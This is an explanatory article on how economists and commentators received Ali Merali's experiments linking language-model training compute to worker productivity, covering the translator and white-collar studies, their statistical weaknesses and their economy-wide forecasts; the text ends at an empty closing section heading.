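# The Reception and Criticism of Ali Merali's Paper on Training Compute and Worker Productivity

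## What the 2024 experiment found and who responded to it

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* is a working paper that Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, posted in September 2024 and revised that December. It reports an experiment in which 300 professional translators worked either with one of thirteen large language models or without one. Merali wanted to measure how translators' productivity changes with the computing power used to train the model. His main finding was that each tenfold increase in that computing power cut the time for a task by 12.3%. In December 2025 he gave the same main title to a second paper, on consultants, data analysts and managers, and some of the best-known reactions to his work concern that later paper.

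Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. According to Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), it grew about ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) defines AI scaling laws as statistical relationships between a system's capabilities and its parameters, compute or data. The best-known laws relate compute to a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Merali looked for the same kind of relationship between compute and outcomes that, unlike loss, have a price: the time a job takes, its quality and what the worker earns.

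Merali ran a randomized experiment, assigning models to translators by chance. The groups therefore differed in other respects only by luck, and such differences tend to shrink as the number of translators grows. If translators had picked their own models, the most skilled or enthusiastic might have picked the strongest ones, and a comparison of their work would have mixed the effect of the model with that of the translator.

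### Design

Merali registered his plan publicly in July 2024, about two weeks before the experiment was due to start. The registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* (Merali 2024), listed a planned sample of 336 translators, 112 for each of three languages, and fourteen groups, one for each model plus a control group without AI. The final number of translators was 300. The entry also listed the main outcomes as productivity against the logarithm of model compute, and how this relationship varies with a translator's initial ability and with task difficulty, as measured by language. Such registration makes it harder for a researcher to run many comparisons and report only the ones that came out well. It is a partial safeguard here because readers must request access to see the full analysis plan.

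The translators came from the freelancing websites Freelancer and Fiverr and worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each first translated one text unaided, which gave Merali a baseline. They then translated five more, with or without a model as randomly assigned, at about ten minutes each. The texts were single paragraphs: summaries of economics papers, a parliamentary question about the harvest, and a passage of fiction. Three professionals graded the translations on a scale up to 7, and a grade of 6 or more earned the translator a $2 bonus.

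Without the bonus, someone paid a flat fee per text would have had good reason to paste in the model's output and move on. Merali's preferred measure of productivity is earnings per minute, calculated as the pay for a task (with or without the bonus) divided by the time taken. Including the bonus combines speed and quality in one number, but the experimenter chooses how much each counts, and a larger bonus would have given quality more weight.

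### Results

Translators without AI averaged 600.7 seconds per task, while those with any of the thirteen models averaged 413.8 seconds, or 31.1% less. This difference between having a model and having none is the access effect.

For translators who all had a model, the slopes measure how outcomes changed as the model's training compute rose. The table gives the change for each tenfold increase in compute. The ranges in the last column are calculated from the standard errors in the paper's tables.

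| Outcome | Change per tenfold compute | Relative size | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 50.9 seconds less | 12.3% | 20 to 82 seconds |
| Grade (out of 7) | 0.25 points higher | 0.18 standard deviations | 0.19 to 0.31 points |
| Total earnings per minute | $0.19 higher | 16.1% | $0.04 to $0.33 |

All three slopes are distinguishable from zero, but the grade slope is by far the most precise, while the earnings slope could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of its headline size to nearly double it. Compute explains less than 1% of the variation in time taken per task, which is unsurprising because the freelancers work at very different speeds. This does not undermine an average effect, but nobody would notice the effect by watching a few translators at work.

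A tenfold increase in compute cut task time by 21.1% for slower translators and 4.9% for faster ones. Merali describes this in the abstract as gains four times larger for lower-skilled workers, which treats speed as a measure of skill.

### Access effect and slope

The 31.1% is the effect of having access to a model, while the 12.3% is the slope, which measures how the effect changes with training compute. If all thirteen models had been equally useful, translators with a model would still have finished well ahead of those without, but the slope would have been zero. If the weakest models had slowed people down about as much as the strongest ones sped them up, the access effect would have been close to zero and the slope steep. The access effect is useful to a translation agency deciding whether to give its staff a chatbot, and the slope to someone who already assumes they will have one and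 wants to know what a larger model would add.

The two numbers also come from different amounts of data. The translators completed 1,800 tasks, of which 300 were the unaided baseline. The paper's regressions on compute use the 1,392 tasks done with a model. By subtraction, only about a hundred follow-up tasks were in the control group. The access effect is also an average over the thirteen models Merali chose, so a stronger or weaker set would have changed it.

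### The December revision and the stated limits

In the December 2024 version, Merali added a regression on the logarithm of task time and a forecast that continued model scaling could raise US productivity by at least 6.9% over the next decade. A forecast needs the log form because in the original regression each tenfold increase in compute removes the same number of seconds, about 51. Eight such increases would cut the average task from 413.8 seconds to roughly zero, which is absurd. In the log regression, each increase removes the same percentage of the remaining time. At 12.3% per increase, eight increases would leave about 35% of the original time.

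Merali acknowledges that the experiment tested a single skill, that the tasks were short, and that the thirteen models spanned just over two orders of magnitude of training compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, a later LessWrong forum post about his work, Merali (2026) puts the growth of compute in his 2025 sample at roughly sixfold a year. At that pace, compute grows by two orders of magnitude in about two and a half years, so a ten-year projection depends mostly on the slope holding at scales that the translation experiment did not reach.

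### Responses to the translation paper

Few economists or forecasters have responded to the 2024 paper in print. The most direct reply came from CLEAR Global, a charity that works on translation and language technology, after Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, discussed the paper in one of his daily LinkedIn videos. CLEAR Global opened its post with the idea that language models are "increasing the number of people employed in translation", but immediately conceded that neither Thompson nor Merali had quite said this. The experiment could not have shown it, since Merali measured the time, grades and pay of people he had already hired.

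CLEAR Global accepted the slope, calling it "hardly surprising". Its objections concerned translators' real-world fees and the results for Arabic. It also complained that Merali had given no data on whether the models helped or hindered translation at all. The December version does report this access effect, at least for the three languages combined.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a 2026 policy review from a US research centre that argues against new AI regulation, describes the experiment accurately. It gives all three slopes for a tenfold increase in compute and repeats the finding about lower-skilled translators. The review cites the result as another example of AI helping the weaker workers most, a pattern it also finds in writing, customer support and software development. It does not discuss Merali's forecast of 6.9% for the United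 States or include it in its survey of economy-wide estimates, which range from Daron Acemoglu's figure of less than 0.66% for total factor productivity over ten years to a Goldman Sachs estimate of 7% for annual global GDP.

The International Center for Law & Economics' short summary, *The AI Jobs Panic Is Still Waiting on the Evidence* (May 2026), is less careful. It says that translators "saw their earnings per minute rise 16% when using more advanced AI models". This is not exactly false, but it leaves out "per tenfold compute". On the paper's straight-line estimate, a model with a hundred times the compute would correspond to a rise of about 32%. The summary also lists the result among studies in which researchers "gave some workers access to AI tools and others none". A reader will naturally take the 16% as the gain from having AI at all and compare it with the 40% time saving for writers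 and the 55.8% for programmers in the same passage.

This makes the translation result look weaker than it was. The comparable figure is the access effect of 31.1%. For someone on a fixed fee per text, going from 600.7 to 413.8 seconds would raise pay per minute by about 45%, before any bonus. No critic seems to have pointed out the slip, which is visible when one compares the summary with the paper. Merali also blurs the distinction a little in the literature review of the 2025 paper, which lists the translation experiment among studies of the "uplift" from generative AI, next to several that only compared workers with and without a model.

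There is little recorded response from academic economists. RePEc, an index of economics research, announced the paper in four of its subject bulletins in October 2024. Its entry for *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* lists one citing work, a 2025 paper by Maximilian Schaefer on the returns from data in prediction tasks. The index is incomplete (it omits the law and economics centre's review), so the true count is higher, but nothing in it suggests a debate. The 2025 paper acknowledges comments and suggestions from the economists Pascual Restrepo, Jason Abaluck and Tom Cunningham, which does not show that they endorse the results.

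### Responses to the 2025 paper

The 2025 follow-up drew a wider audience. In it, Merali gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers access to one of thirteen AI models or to none, and estimated that continued scaling could raise US productivity by about 20% over a decade. In January 2026 the economist Tyler Cowen posted the abstract on his widely read blog, *Marginal Revolution*, under the title "Claims about AI productivity improvements". He named Merali and Merali's university but added no comment, and the word "claims" is weak evidence that he had doubts. His post brought attention only to the 2025 paper.

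Merali presented the same paper on LessWrong, where much of the discussion concerns AI, on 16 January 2026. The post also restates the translation results and calls the two experiments "strikingly similar". Both found that tasks took less time with models trained on more compute, but the effect was about half as large in the newer experiment. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced task time by 5.9% according to the post and 6.3% according to the paper, compared with 12.3% for the translators.

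The 2025 paper cites the same preregistration number that Merali had used for the translators. The public part of that entry, last updated on 18 July 2024, describes only translators. The closed analysis plan may cover the other professions, but readers cannot confirm from the public entry that Merali fixed the outcomes for consultants, analysts and managers in advance. This point comes from comparing the documents, not from a published critic.

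LessWrong readers questioned the 2025 paper, including its estimate of the effect of compute, in much more detail than anyone has questioned the 2024 translation paper. The 2024 paper depends on the same kind of estimate, although the readers' comments were not about the translators.

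## Whether the result measures the effect of compute

Merali presents the translation result as a scaling law for training compute. In the abstract of the 2024 paper he writes that a tenfold increase in compute "improved" task completion speed by 12.3%, and in the results section, more cautiously, that it "was associated with" the saving. "Improved" implies that compute caused the saving, but the experiment did not randomize compute. Merali randomly assigned models to translators, while developers had decided how much compute to spend on each model. Models with more compute also tend to be newer, to come from different companies and to have better post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer usefully. Merali's regressions control for the language and the text being translated, but not for any feature of the model other than its compute. No published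 critic appears to have raised this objection to the translation paper.

### Confounding across model families

Suppose one developer sells three models that took 1, 2 and 4 units of compute to train, and another sells three that took 10, 20 and 40. Translators need 450 seconds per task with each of the first developer's models and 400 with each of the second's, perhaps because the second developer had better training data. Extra compute makes no difference within either family. A regression across all six models would still show a saving of about 40 seconds for each tenfold increase in compute, close to the 51 seconds Merali found.

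The obvious check is to compare models within a family, or at least to give each family its own baseline. Outsiders cannot do this for the translation experiment because the paper's text and tables name only one of the thirteen models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the public part of the registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, names none. The models in the 2025 experiment ranged from Meta's Llama-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5. A LessWrong reader asked Merali to label the points on his graph so that family effects would be visible. In a reply under the LessWrong post *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali wrote that each point is the average for one model, and that the fitted line can miss the points slightly because some models had more observations or harder tasks than others.

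*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect confounding, which is that AI companies choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, for instance in small trial runs. A regression will overestimate the effect of compute if the companies with the best algorithms also use the most compute, and underestimate it if a company with a lead in algorithms sees no need to spend heavily on compute. Whitfill was criticizing estimates of algorithmic progress in language models, not Merali's work. One remedy he proposes is an experiment that randomly assigns compute or algorithms, which would mean training models for the purpose.

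### Persuasion experiments with matched post-training

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), which Merali cites as a forerunner, came closer to isolating the effect of scale. The researchers had 24 language models write 720 short messages on US political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 Americans. Twenty-two of the models came from five families that were available in several sizes. For these, the researchers used versions that developers had not already tuned, and tuned them all on the same 10,000 examples. Persuasiveness rose by 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size (measured in parameters, not compute), or about 2.9 points for a tenfold increase. The result held when they allowed each family its own baseline. They noted, however, that model size was not randomly assigned, so other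 differences between the models could still confound the result.

A later paper by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), separates scale from post-training more directly. The researchers had British adults discuss politics with models spanning four orders of magnitude of training compute. They gave some of the models identical post-training and left others as their developers had tuned them.

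| Models | Change in persuasion per tenfold compute | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Identical post-training | +1.83 points | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Developers' own post-training | +0.32 points | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| All models | +1.59 points | 1.07 to 2.13 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet belongs in the middle row, and so, presumably, do most of the other models that Merali's translators used. The top row gives him some support, since more compute did make models more persuasive when post-training was the same. But the effect was hard to find among models as companies sell them. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Hackenburg and colleagues believed to be equal in scale, differed by 3.50 points, more than the 3.19 points they predicted from a hundredfold increase in compute. These results are for persuasion rather than translation, and the middle row is too imprecise to show that compute stops mattering. Still,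 they make it risky to attribute a slope across commercial models to compute alone.

Compute figures for closed models are also rough, because developers rarely publish them. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied an outside estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on what industry insiders said. Random errors in compute estimates flatten the measured slope between compute and the outcome. If the estimators had partly inferred compute from a model's performance, their errors would make the slope steeper.

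Training compute does not include the computation a model does while answering, a limit that Merali acknowledges for his 2025 results. This probably matters less for the experiment with translators, because Merali planned to finish it in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering.

### Group sizes and standard errors

Three hundred translators sounds like a large experiment, but Merali spread them over fourteen groups. At five follow-up tasks each, the control group's 108 tasks came from about 22 people. Each model had about 107 tasks, so again roughly 22 people. (The registry entry could also mean that translators drew a new group for every task, in which case more people worked with each model, on fewer tasks each.)

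Five translations by one person provide less evidence than five by different people, because a slow translator is usually slow every time. Economists normally allow for this by clustering the standard errors, which means treating each person's tasks as a group when calculating how far chance could have moved an estimate. The tables in the translation paper mention no clustering, by translator or by model. Each translator used the same model throughout. If differences between translators accounted for half of the variation in outcomes, the correct standard errors would be about 1.7 times as large. The grade slope would still be clearly statistically significant, but the time slope would fall just short of the usual 5% threshold and the earnings slope well short of it. The one-half is illustrative, and Merali could calculate the real figure from his data.

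The p-value Merali reports for the earnings slope does not match his table. In the text he gives it as 0.001, meaning that if compute and earnings were unrelated, a slope this far from zero would turn up by chance in about one in a thousand experiments. The table gives an estimate of 0.192 with a standard error of 0.0755, which implies a p-value of about 0.01, or one in a hundred. The result is still significant by the usual standard, but the evidence is weaker than he reports.

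Clustering by model is a more serious matter, because models can differ for reasons that have nothing to do with compute. Let τ be the typical size of those differences, σ the typical variation between tasks, n the number of tasks per model and x the logarithm of a model's compute. The standard error of the slope is then approximately

SE = √[(τ² + σ²/n) / Σ(x − x̄)²],

where the sum runs over the thirteen models. More translators raise n and shrink the second term in the numerator, but they do nothing to τ. In the translation data σ is about 496 seconds, and the sum, worked out from the published standard errors, is about 9.2. With τ at zero the formula reproduces the paper's standard error of 15.8 seconds. If models of equal compute typically differed by 50 seconds, about an eighth of the average task, the standard error would be 23 seconds and the time slope would sit right at the edge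 of significance for thirteen models. Even with a million translators it could not fall below about 16 seconds.

In their 2024 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated τ at 0.98 percentage points after accounting for model size. Differences that size doesn't explain therefore exist even among models that mostly had identical tuning. Merali's tables don't include an equivalent figure.

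### Linear and logarithmic fits

The 12.3% comes from a straight line. Without controls, the fitted equation is

time in seconds = 1,687 − 51.4 × log₁₀(training compute).

The straight-line fit predicts a task time of zero just short of 10³³ FLOP, which Merali's logarithmic regression never does. The regression's coefficient of −0.0956 implies a 9.1% reduction in task time per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 16%, though the abstract still gives the reduction as 12.3%.

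The fits disagree because the task times are very uneven. The typical deviation from the line, 496 seconds, is larger than the average task time, so a few tasks must have taken very long, and they strongly affect an average measured in seconds. The fits also disagree about language. Tasks in Hindi took 29 seconds less than tasks in Spanish on the straight-line fit, a difference that could be due to chance, but 43% less on the logarithmic fit.

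The choice of fit matters more the further one extrapolates. Merali's forecast assumes models of 10³⁰ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude beyond the average in his sample. At that scale, the average task becomes about 65% shorter with the straight line and about 39% shorter with the logarithmic fit.

Merali used logarithms of task time in his second experiment, so its 5.9% should be compared with the 9.1% figure for translators. On that basis, the effect on consultants, analysts and managers was about two-thirds of the effect on translators, rather than half.

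### The split between compute and algorithmic progress

In the 2025 paper, Merali tried to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithmic progress, the improvement in models that does not come from more training compute. He first related task time to the model's release date, counted in months from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and found that time fell by about 8.3% a year from all kinds of improvement combined. He then related task time to compute alone and found a coefficient of −0.0608 per tenfold increase. Compute in his sample grew about 6.1-fold a year, or 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a log scale, so he credited compute with 4.8 percentage points of the annual 8.3 and algorithmic progress with the remaining 3.5. The abstract gives the split as 56% to 44%, but 4.8 divided by 8.3 is 58%, the figure in the paper's discussion section.

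LessWrong readers objected that a regression on compute alone also captures the effect of algorithmic progress, because models with more compute are usually newer. The objection is correct, and the paper's numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose that compute had no effect, that task time fell by 8.3% for each year later a model was released, and that models with ten times the compute were released 0.73 years later on average. The regression on compute alone would then give −0.083 × 0.73, or −0.061, which is the coefficient Merali found. His method would therefore attribute 58% of the gains to compute, even though compute had no effect in this example.

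The 0.73 figure is plausible. If compute rose exactly 6.1-fold a year with release date, a tenfold increase would take 1.27 years. In real samples, the two are less closely related because some new models are small. A correlation of about 0.76 between release date and log compute would bring the figure down to 0.73. Compute may still have had an effect, but the regression could not establish whether it did.

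A better test would include both release date and compute in the same regression, to compare models of the same age trained with different amounts of compute. Merali writes that he combined the two, but the result does not appear in any of the paper's thirty tables. The estimate would probably be imprecise, because there are only thirteen models and the newer ones tend to be larger.

The subtraction is also flawed because the two regressions use different samples, as the tables show. The regression on release date includes the control group, which had no AI and which Merali placed at month zero, while the regression on compute includes only people who had a model. If every model had saved the same amount of time, release date would still appear to matter, because everyone at month zero had no help. Part of the 8.3% may therefore be the effect of having access to AI, which Merali's subtraction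 would count as algorithmic progress.

Even without these problems, the split would be much more uncertain than Merali's concession of "some uncertainty in the exact split" suggests. The compute coefficient has a p-value of about 0.31, and its 95% range runs from −0.18 to +0.06. Taken at face value, that range allows compute's share to be anything from below zero to more than the whole 8.3%. For consultants alone, the estimate has the opposite sign, linking more compute to slower work, though this too could easily be chance.

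The 2025 paper cites the registration number for the translator study, but Merali had filed a separate registry entry for white-collar work in May 2025, when he planned to use sixteen models and five professions. The public part of that entry gives the main analysis as log productivity against log compute and does not mention release date. The relationship he registered as the main one has a p-value of 0.31, while the 8% a year in the abstract comes from an analysis that the public entry does not list, though the closed analysis plan may include it.

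Release date also reflects more than compute. The blog post *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), which discusses forecasts of AI progress and not Merali's paper, notes that release date combines compute with staff at AI labs, data and capital investment, all of which have grown rapidly. The effects of compute and algorithms may not be cleanly separable. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, summarizes research that attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to innovations that save more compute in larger training runs. Because these gains depend on scale, they come from compute and algorithms jointly.

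### Choosing between real models

Whether the gains come from compute itself or from the data and post-training that accompany it matters little to a translation agency, which cannot buy them separately. If models trained with more compute are also better, the slope relating compute to productivity is a fair guide to the value of an upgrade, whatever the cause. It would be a better guide if the models were named, since the agency will be choosing between particular products.

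A forecast based on the slope also assumes that the other improvements will keep arriving alongside compute at about the rate they did among these thirteen models. If a developer spent ten times as much on training compute but left the data, algorithms and post-training unchanged, the gain would include only the effect of compute itself, which neither of Merali's experiments isolates.

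## Whether ten-minute translations can stand for other work

External validity is how far a result holds for people, tasks and settings outside the experiment. Random assignment doesn't ensure it. Merali could have measured the slope perfectly for freelancers translating paragraphs and still have learned little about accountants, or about translators working on a 300-page contract. He leaves other domains to further research, yet he also extrapolates the result to the whole US economy.

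### Translators and their texts

Translation ranks near the top of most lists of occupations exposed to AI. Language models take in and produce text, and a short paragraph contains nearly everything needed to translate it. Translators had also used machine translation for years before ChatGPT. Merali's participants rated their familiarity with AI tools at 4.15 out of 5, against 3.62 among the consultants, analysts and managers he recruited later. The access effect of 31.1% therefore probably overstates the effect in office work. The slope is harder to judge. If a weak model already produces passable Spanish, a stronger one can add little, so the slope could be steeper in jobs that weak models cannot do at all.

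Three of the six texts were summaries of economics papers, and another was about a football coach's sponsorship deal with Pepsi. Participants had no client to consult, no list of required terms to follow and no second translator to revise the draft. They rated the tasks as moderately similar to their professional work, at 3.53 out of 5. If drafting takes up half of a translator's working day and AI does not affect the rest, saving 12.3% of drafting time saves about 6% of the day. But the slope could be steeper for longer documents, because stronger models are better at keeping names and terms consistent over many pages.

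Even within the experiment, the time taken depended a good deal on the text. In the regression on compute, the slowest text took 172 seconds longer than the quickest, more than three times the effect of a tenfold increase in compute. Merali does not give a slope for each text, so readers cannot check whether one or two texts produced most of the result.

### CLEAR Global's objections

CLEAR Global raised the most practical objection to the translation paper: agencies often pay much less for correcting machine output, or post-editing, than for translating from scratch. Merali paid the same fee whether or not the translator had a model, so all the time saved raised earnings per minute. If an agency cut its fee by 31% when it introduced AI, a translator would earn the same per minute as before, and a larger cut would leave the translator earning less. The objection counts against reading the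 16.1% as a forecast of translators' incomes, but not against using earnings per minute to measure productivity, which requires a fixed price.

Earnings per minute has another weakness, which no published critic seems to have mentioned. A translator who took the average time and earned the bonus on every text would make about 53 cents a minute, yet Merali reports an average of $1.18. Unless he calculated pay differently than he describes, tasks finished very quickly must be raising the average. Someone who pastes in the model's output, submits it after one minute and gets the bonus earns $3.67 a minute, about seven times as much as the translator who took the average time. The earnings slope may therefore depend heavily on a small number of very fast translations.

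Merali reports how access to a model affected both time and quality, though CLEAR Global mistakenly thought the paper left this out. The average grade was 4.71 with a model and 4.51 without (p = 0.148), a difference that is statistically significant only after Merali controls for language and text.

The charity also thought the data suggested that translating into Arabic might take longer with a language model. That idea probably comes from the regression on compute, which has a coefficient of about 67 seconds for Arabic. The coefficient shows that Arabic translators were slower than Spanish ones, but everyone in that regression had a model, so it can't show whether AI slowed the Arabic translators down. The difference also disappears in the logarithmic fit.

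CLEAR Global was right, however, that the question deserves an answer. Merali does not report the effect of access separately for each language, and any estimate would be rough, because there were only 108 unaided follow-up tasks, or about 36 per language. The paper also omits the interaction between compute and language, which the registry entry, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, lists among the main outcomes. Three languages are also a small sample, and all three are among the world's most widely spoken. According to CLEAR Global's post, around 45 of some 7,000 languages have enough training data.

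### The 2025 experiment as a test of generality

Merali's follow-up is the best available evidence on whether the translation result holds for other work. He recruited most of the participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and turned away about 90% of applicants. Those who remained had at least a year's experience in their field and reported salaries above $40,000. He wrote three tasks for each of the three professions. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's error-filled report on opening a textile factory in Greece, using two long documents from the International Monetary Fund. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus another $15 for a grade of at least 5 out of 7.

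These tasks are closer to real assignments than a single paragraph is, though Merali acknowledges that they are still short compared with projects that take days. Although the study involved "over 500 professionals", the regressions on compute include only 316 submissions, or about 24 per model, compared with 1,392 for the translators.

Merali's May 2025 registration included solicitors and software engineers, but the paper leaves out both professions. He had also planned for 250 people and ended up with twice as many. The paper explains neither change. Including law and programming would have been useful, since errors in both can be costly and hard to spot.

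Access to AI raised pay per minute substantially, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Merali reports that base earnings per minute, without the bonus, rose by 81.3%, from $0.69 to $1.24. The $0.69 is the constant from a regression with controls, so it is the predicted figure for one particular profession and task. The control group actually averaged $0.98, and the raw gain over that average is about 50%. Workers with AI took only 101 seconds less on tasks that averaged 1,600 seconds without it, a saving of 6% that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. As with the translators, a few very quick submissions can raise average pay per minute while barely changing the average time. These discrepancies come from the paper's own tables, not from a published critic.

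The saving of about 8% for each year of model progress covers two kinds of task. Merali separated analytical tasks, such as interpreting a statistical test, from "agentic" ones that needed other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it.

| Outcome | Analytical tasks | Tasks needing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Access effect on total earnings per minute | +$1.58 | +$0.34 |
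| Access effect on grade (out of 7) | +0.82 | +0.27 |
| Less time per year of model progress | 10.7% | 4.8% |
| The same, with controls for workers' background | 10.5% | 9.6% |

The difference in total earnings is statistically significant (p = 0.043), which is a fair reason not to apply one number to all office work. But the models worked through a chat window and could not operate the spreadsheet or send the email. Merali acknowledges that this probably understates what current AI products can do. The last row of the table also weakens his claim that tasks needing tools benefit more slowly from better models, because the gap almost disappears once he controls for workers' demographics, abilities and familiarity with AI.

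### Better models, same grades

In the translation experiment, grades rose by 0.25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Merali found no such rise for analytical tasks in 2025. People working with a model averaged about 4.35 out of 7 whether the model was weak or strong (p ≈ 0.85 for the slope), compared with 3.52 for people working without AI. When the models did the tasks alone, their grades on the same scale rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, and the best models averaged above 6. Merali concludes that people improved the drafts of weak models and made those of the best models worse.

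LessWrong readers doubted that the data could support this. One estimated by eye a slope of about 0.3 and asked why the line was flat. After Merali explained why the line could differ from the plotted averages, the reader asked for error bars, pointing out that a null result may mean either no effect or too little data to find one. Another thought that removing either of two outlying models might change the result.

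The paper's appendix partly settles this. The estimated slope is −0.03 points, with a standard error of 0.155 and a 95% range of roughly −0.34 to +0.28. People using the models therefore did not gain the 0.51 points that the models gained alone. But the range includes the translators' 0.25, so the two experiments do not clearly disagree about quality. The range would be even wider if it allowed for non-compute differences between models.

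If the flat line is real, workers' choices about how much to check could explain part of it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse a mathematical model, without data, in which a worker sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it and then spends time *t* checking the result. The number of successful projects is

(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀),

where *s* is the AI's scale on a logarithmic scale, α is how well scale translates into success on this kind of task, *C* is the worker's total time and *t*₀ is the time needed to set up each project. More checking makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer of them.

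A worker who knows α gets more done as the AI improves, mostly by checking less and taking on more projects. A worker who overestimates α checks too little, so total output can fall as the AI gets better. Suppose setup takes one unit of time and the worker believes the AI succeeds 50% of the time when it really succeeds 29% of the time. The formula implies that the worker stops checking altogether and more than doubles the number of projects, but completes about 8% fewer successful ones than with no AI. Workers who underestimate the AI still benefit from scale, but more slowly.

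In Qi and Wang's model, flat or even falling quality is not necessarily a mistake, because even a perfectly informed worker accepts a lower success rate per project in return for doing more projects. Some of Merali's participants may have made a similar trade, since a better language model let them finish sooner. But Merali's account of the strongest language models requires that people made good work worse, and Qi and Wang's model cannot reproduce this because it assumes that checking never damages a correct answer.

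The gap between models working alone and people working with them also limits what broader tests can show. *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark, draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP, a far wider sample of work than either of Merali's experiments. But its main results measure the quality of what models produce by themselves, and Merali's evidence suggests that this can improve a great deal even when the people using the models don't produce better work.

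In the LessWrong post *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali announced two projects that would extend the evidence. ECONbench is to be a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who repeat standard tasks whenever a developer releases a major model. The other project will use multi-day tasks in machine-learning research and scientific discovery. Neither appears to have produced published results yet.

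### From task times to the US economy

Merali bases both of his national forecasts on a method from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first circulated in 2024). The method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in growth accounting. The theorem implies that if the cost of an activity that makes up 1% of the economy falls by 10%, overall productivity rises by about 0.1%. Estimating AI's effect therefore requires knowing what share of the economy's work AI affects and how much AI reduces the cost of that work.

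In Merali's summary, Acemoglu multiplies four numbers. AI could affect 19.9% of tasks, automating them would be profitable in 23% of those cases within ten years, the average saving in labour costs is 27%, and labour makes up 57% of the cost of the tasks:

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7% over ten years.

In the translation paper Merali keeps the first and last numbers. He raises the saving from 27% to 61.2% to allow for larger models, and the profitable share from 23% to 100%:

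0.199 × 0.612 × 0.57 ≈ 6.9%.

The result is almost ten times Acemoglu's, but scaling accounts for a factor of only 2.3. The remaining factor of 4.3 comes from assuming that all exposed tasks are profitable to automate, rather than 23% of them. Merali argues that the 23% came from a study of computer vision, where firms have to buy cameras and other equipment, while running the models for nearly 1,400 translations cost less than a dollar in total. He is right that the computer-vision figure fits language models badly. But a hospital or a bank also has to connect the model to its records, train its staff and decide who answers for mistakes, and a profitable share of 100% leaves out these costs.

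The factor of 2.3 also depends on Merali's assumption that gains in every other exposed job will grow in the same ratio as translators' gains. He scales up Acemoglu's 27%, which came from studies of call-centre workers and writers, by the ratio his slope predicts for translators. The 2025 experiment offers little support for this, since its compute slope was smaller and could easily be zero. Acemoglu also expects AI to take over easy-to-learn tasks first, and *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes that this implies smaller gains as AI moves on to harder ones.

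Merali based his 2025 forecast of about 20% on his 81.3% gain in earnings per minute. He assumed that task time would keep falling by 8% a year and took the fifth year as typical of the decade. By then, workers with AI would be 175% more productive than workers without it, which gives a forecast of 19.9% (0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57).

This calculation is wrong because Merali put the percentage gain in productivity into Acemoglu's formula, which requires the share of cost saved. The two are close for small changes, since a worker who is 10% more productive needs 9% less time. But a worker who is 175% more productive needs 1/2.75 of the time, a saving of about 64%. With that number, the formula gives 7.2%. Cost savings cannot exceed 100%, so the formula can give at most 11.3% with Merali's other inputs. No published critic appears to have pointed this out.

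| Calculation | Share profitable | Saving entered | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Acemoglu, with Merali's scaling only | 23% | 61.2% | 1.6% |
| Acemoglu, with full profitability only | 100% | 27% | 3.1% |
| Merali, 2024 | 100% | 61.2% | 6.9% |
| Merali, 2025, as published | 100% | 175.1% | 19.9% |
| Merali, 2025, with the cost saving | 100% | 63.7% | 7.2% |
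| Merali, 2025, with the cost saving and Acemoglu's 23% | 23% | 63.7% | 1.7% |

Other choices would change the corrected figure. Using the end of the decade instead of its midpoint raises it from 7.2% to 8.6%, while starting from the raw 50% gain in pay lowers it to 6.4%. Hulten's theorem is also an approximation for small changes. If people kept spending the same share of their income on the exposed tasks as these became cheaper, the gain would be about 12%. None of these estimates reaches 20%. The corrected figure is close to the 6.9% from 2024, but this does not independently confirm it, because both calculations use the same exposure and labour shares and assume full profitability.

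An Effective Altruism Forum post, *contra acemoglu on ai*, argues that Acemoglu's framework is too pessimistic because it leaves out the most important ways AI could affect growth, above all by speeding up research. It suggests that even a moderate shift towards research that relies on computing power could double the rate of productivity growth. Merali makes a similar point when he calls his estimates a possible lower bound. That may well be true, but timing translators and consultants provides no evidence about the pace of scientific discovery.

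One of the sources Merali cited for this point in 2024 has since been discredited. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had reported that an AI tool greatly increased the discovery of new materials at a large company. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Merali could not have known this in December 2024, and he did not use the study in any of his calculations. In the 2025 paper he replaced the citation with the example of AI's success in predicting protein structures.

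## How the paper compares with other randomized studies of AI at work

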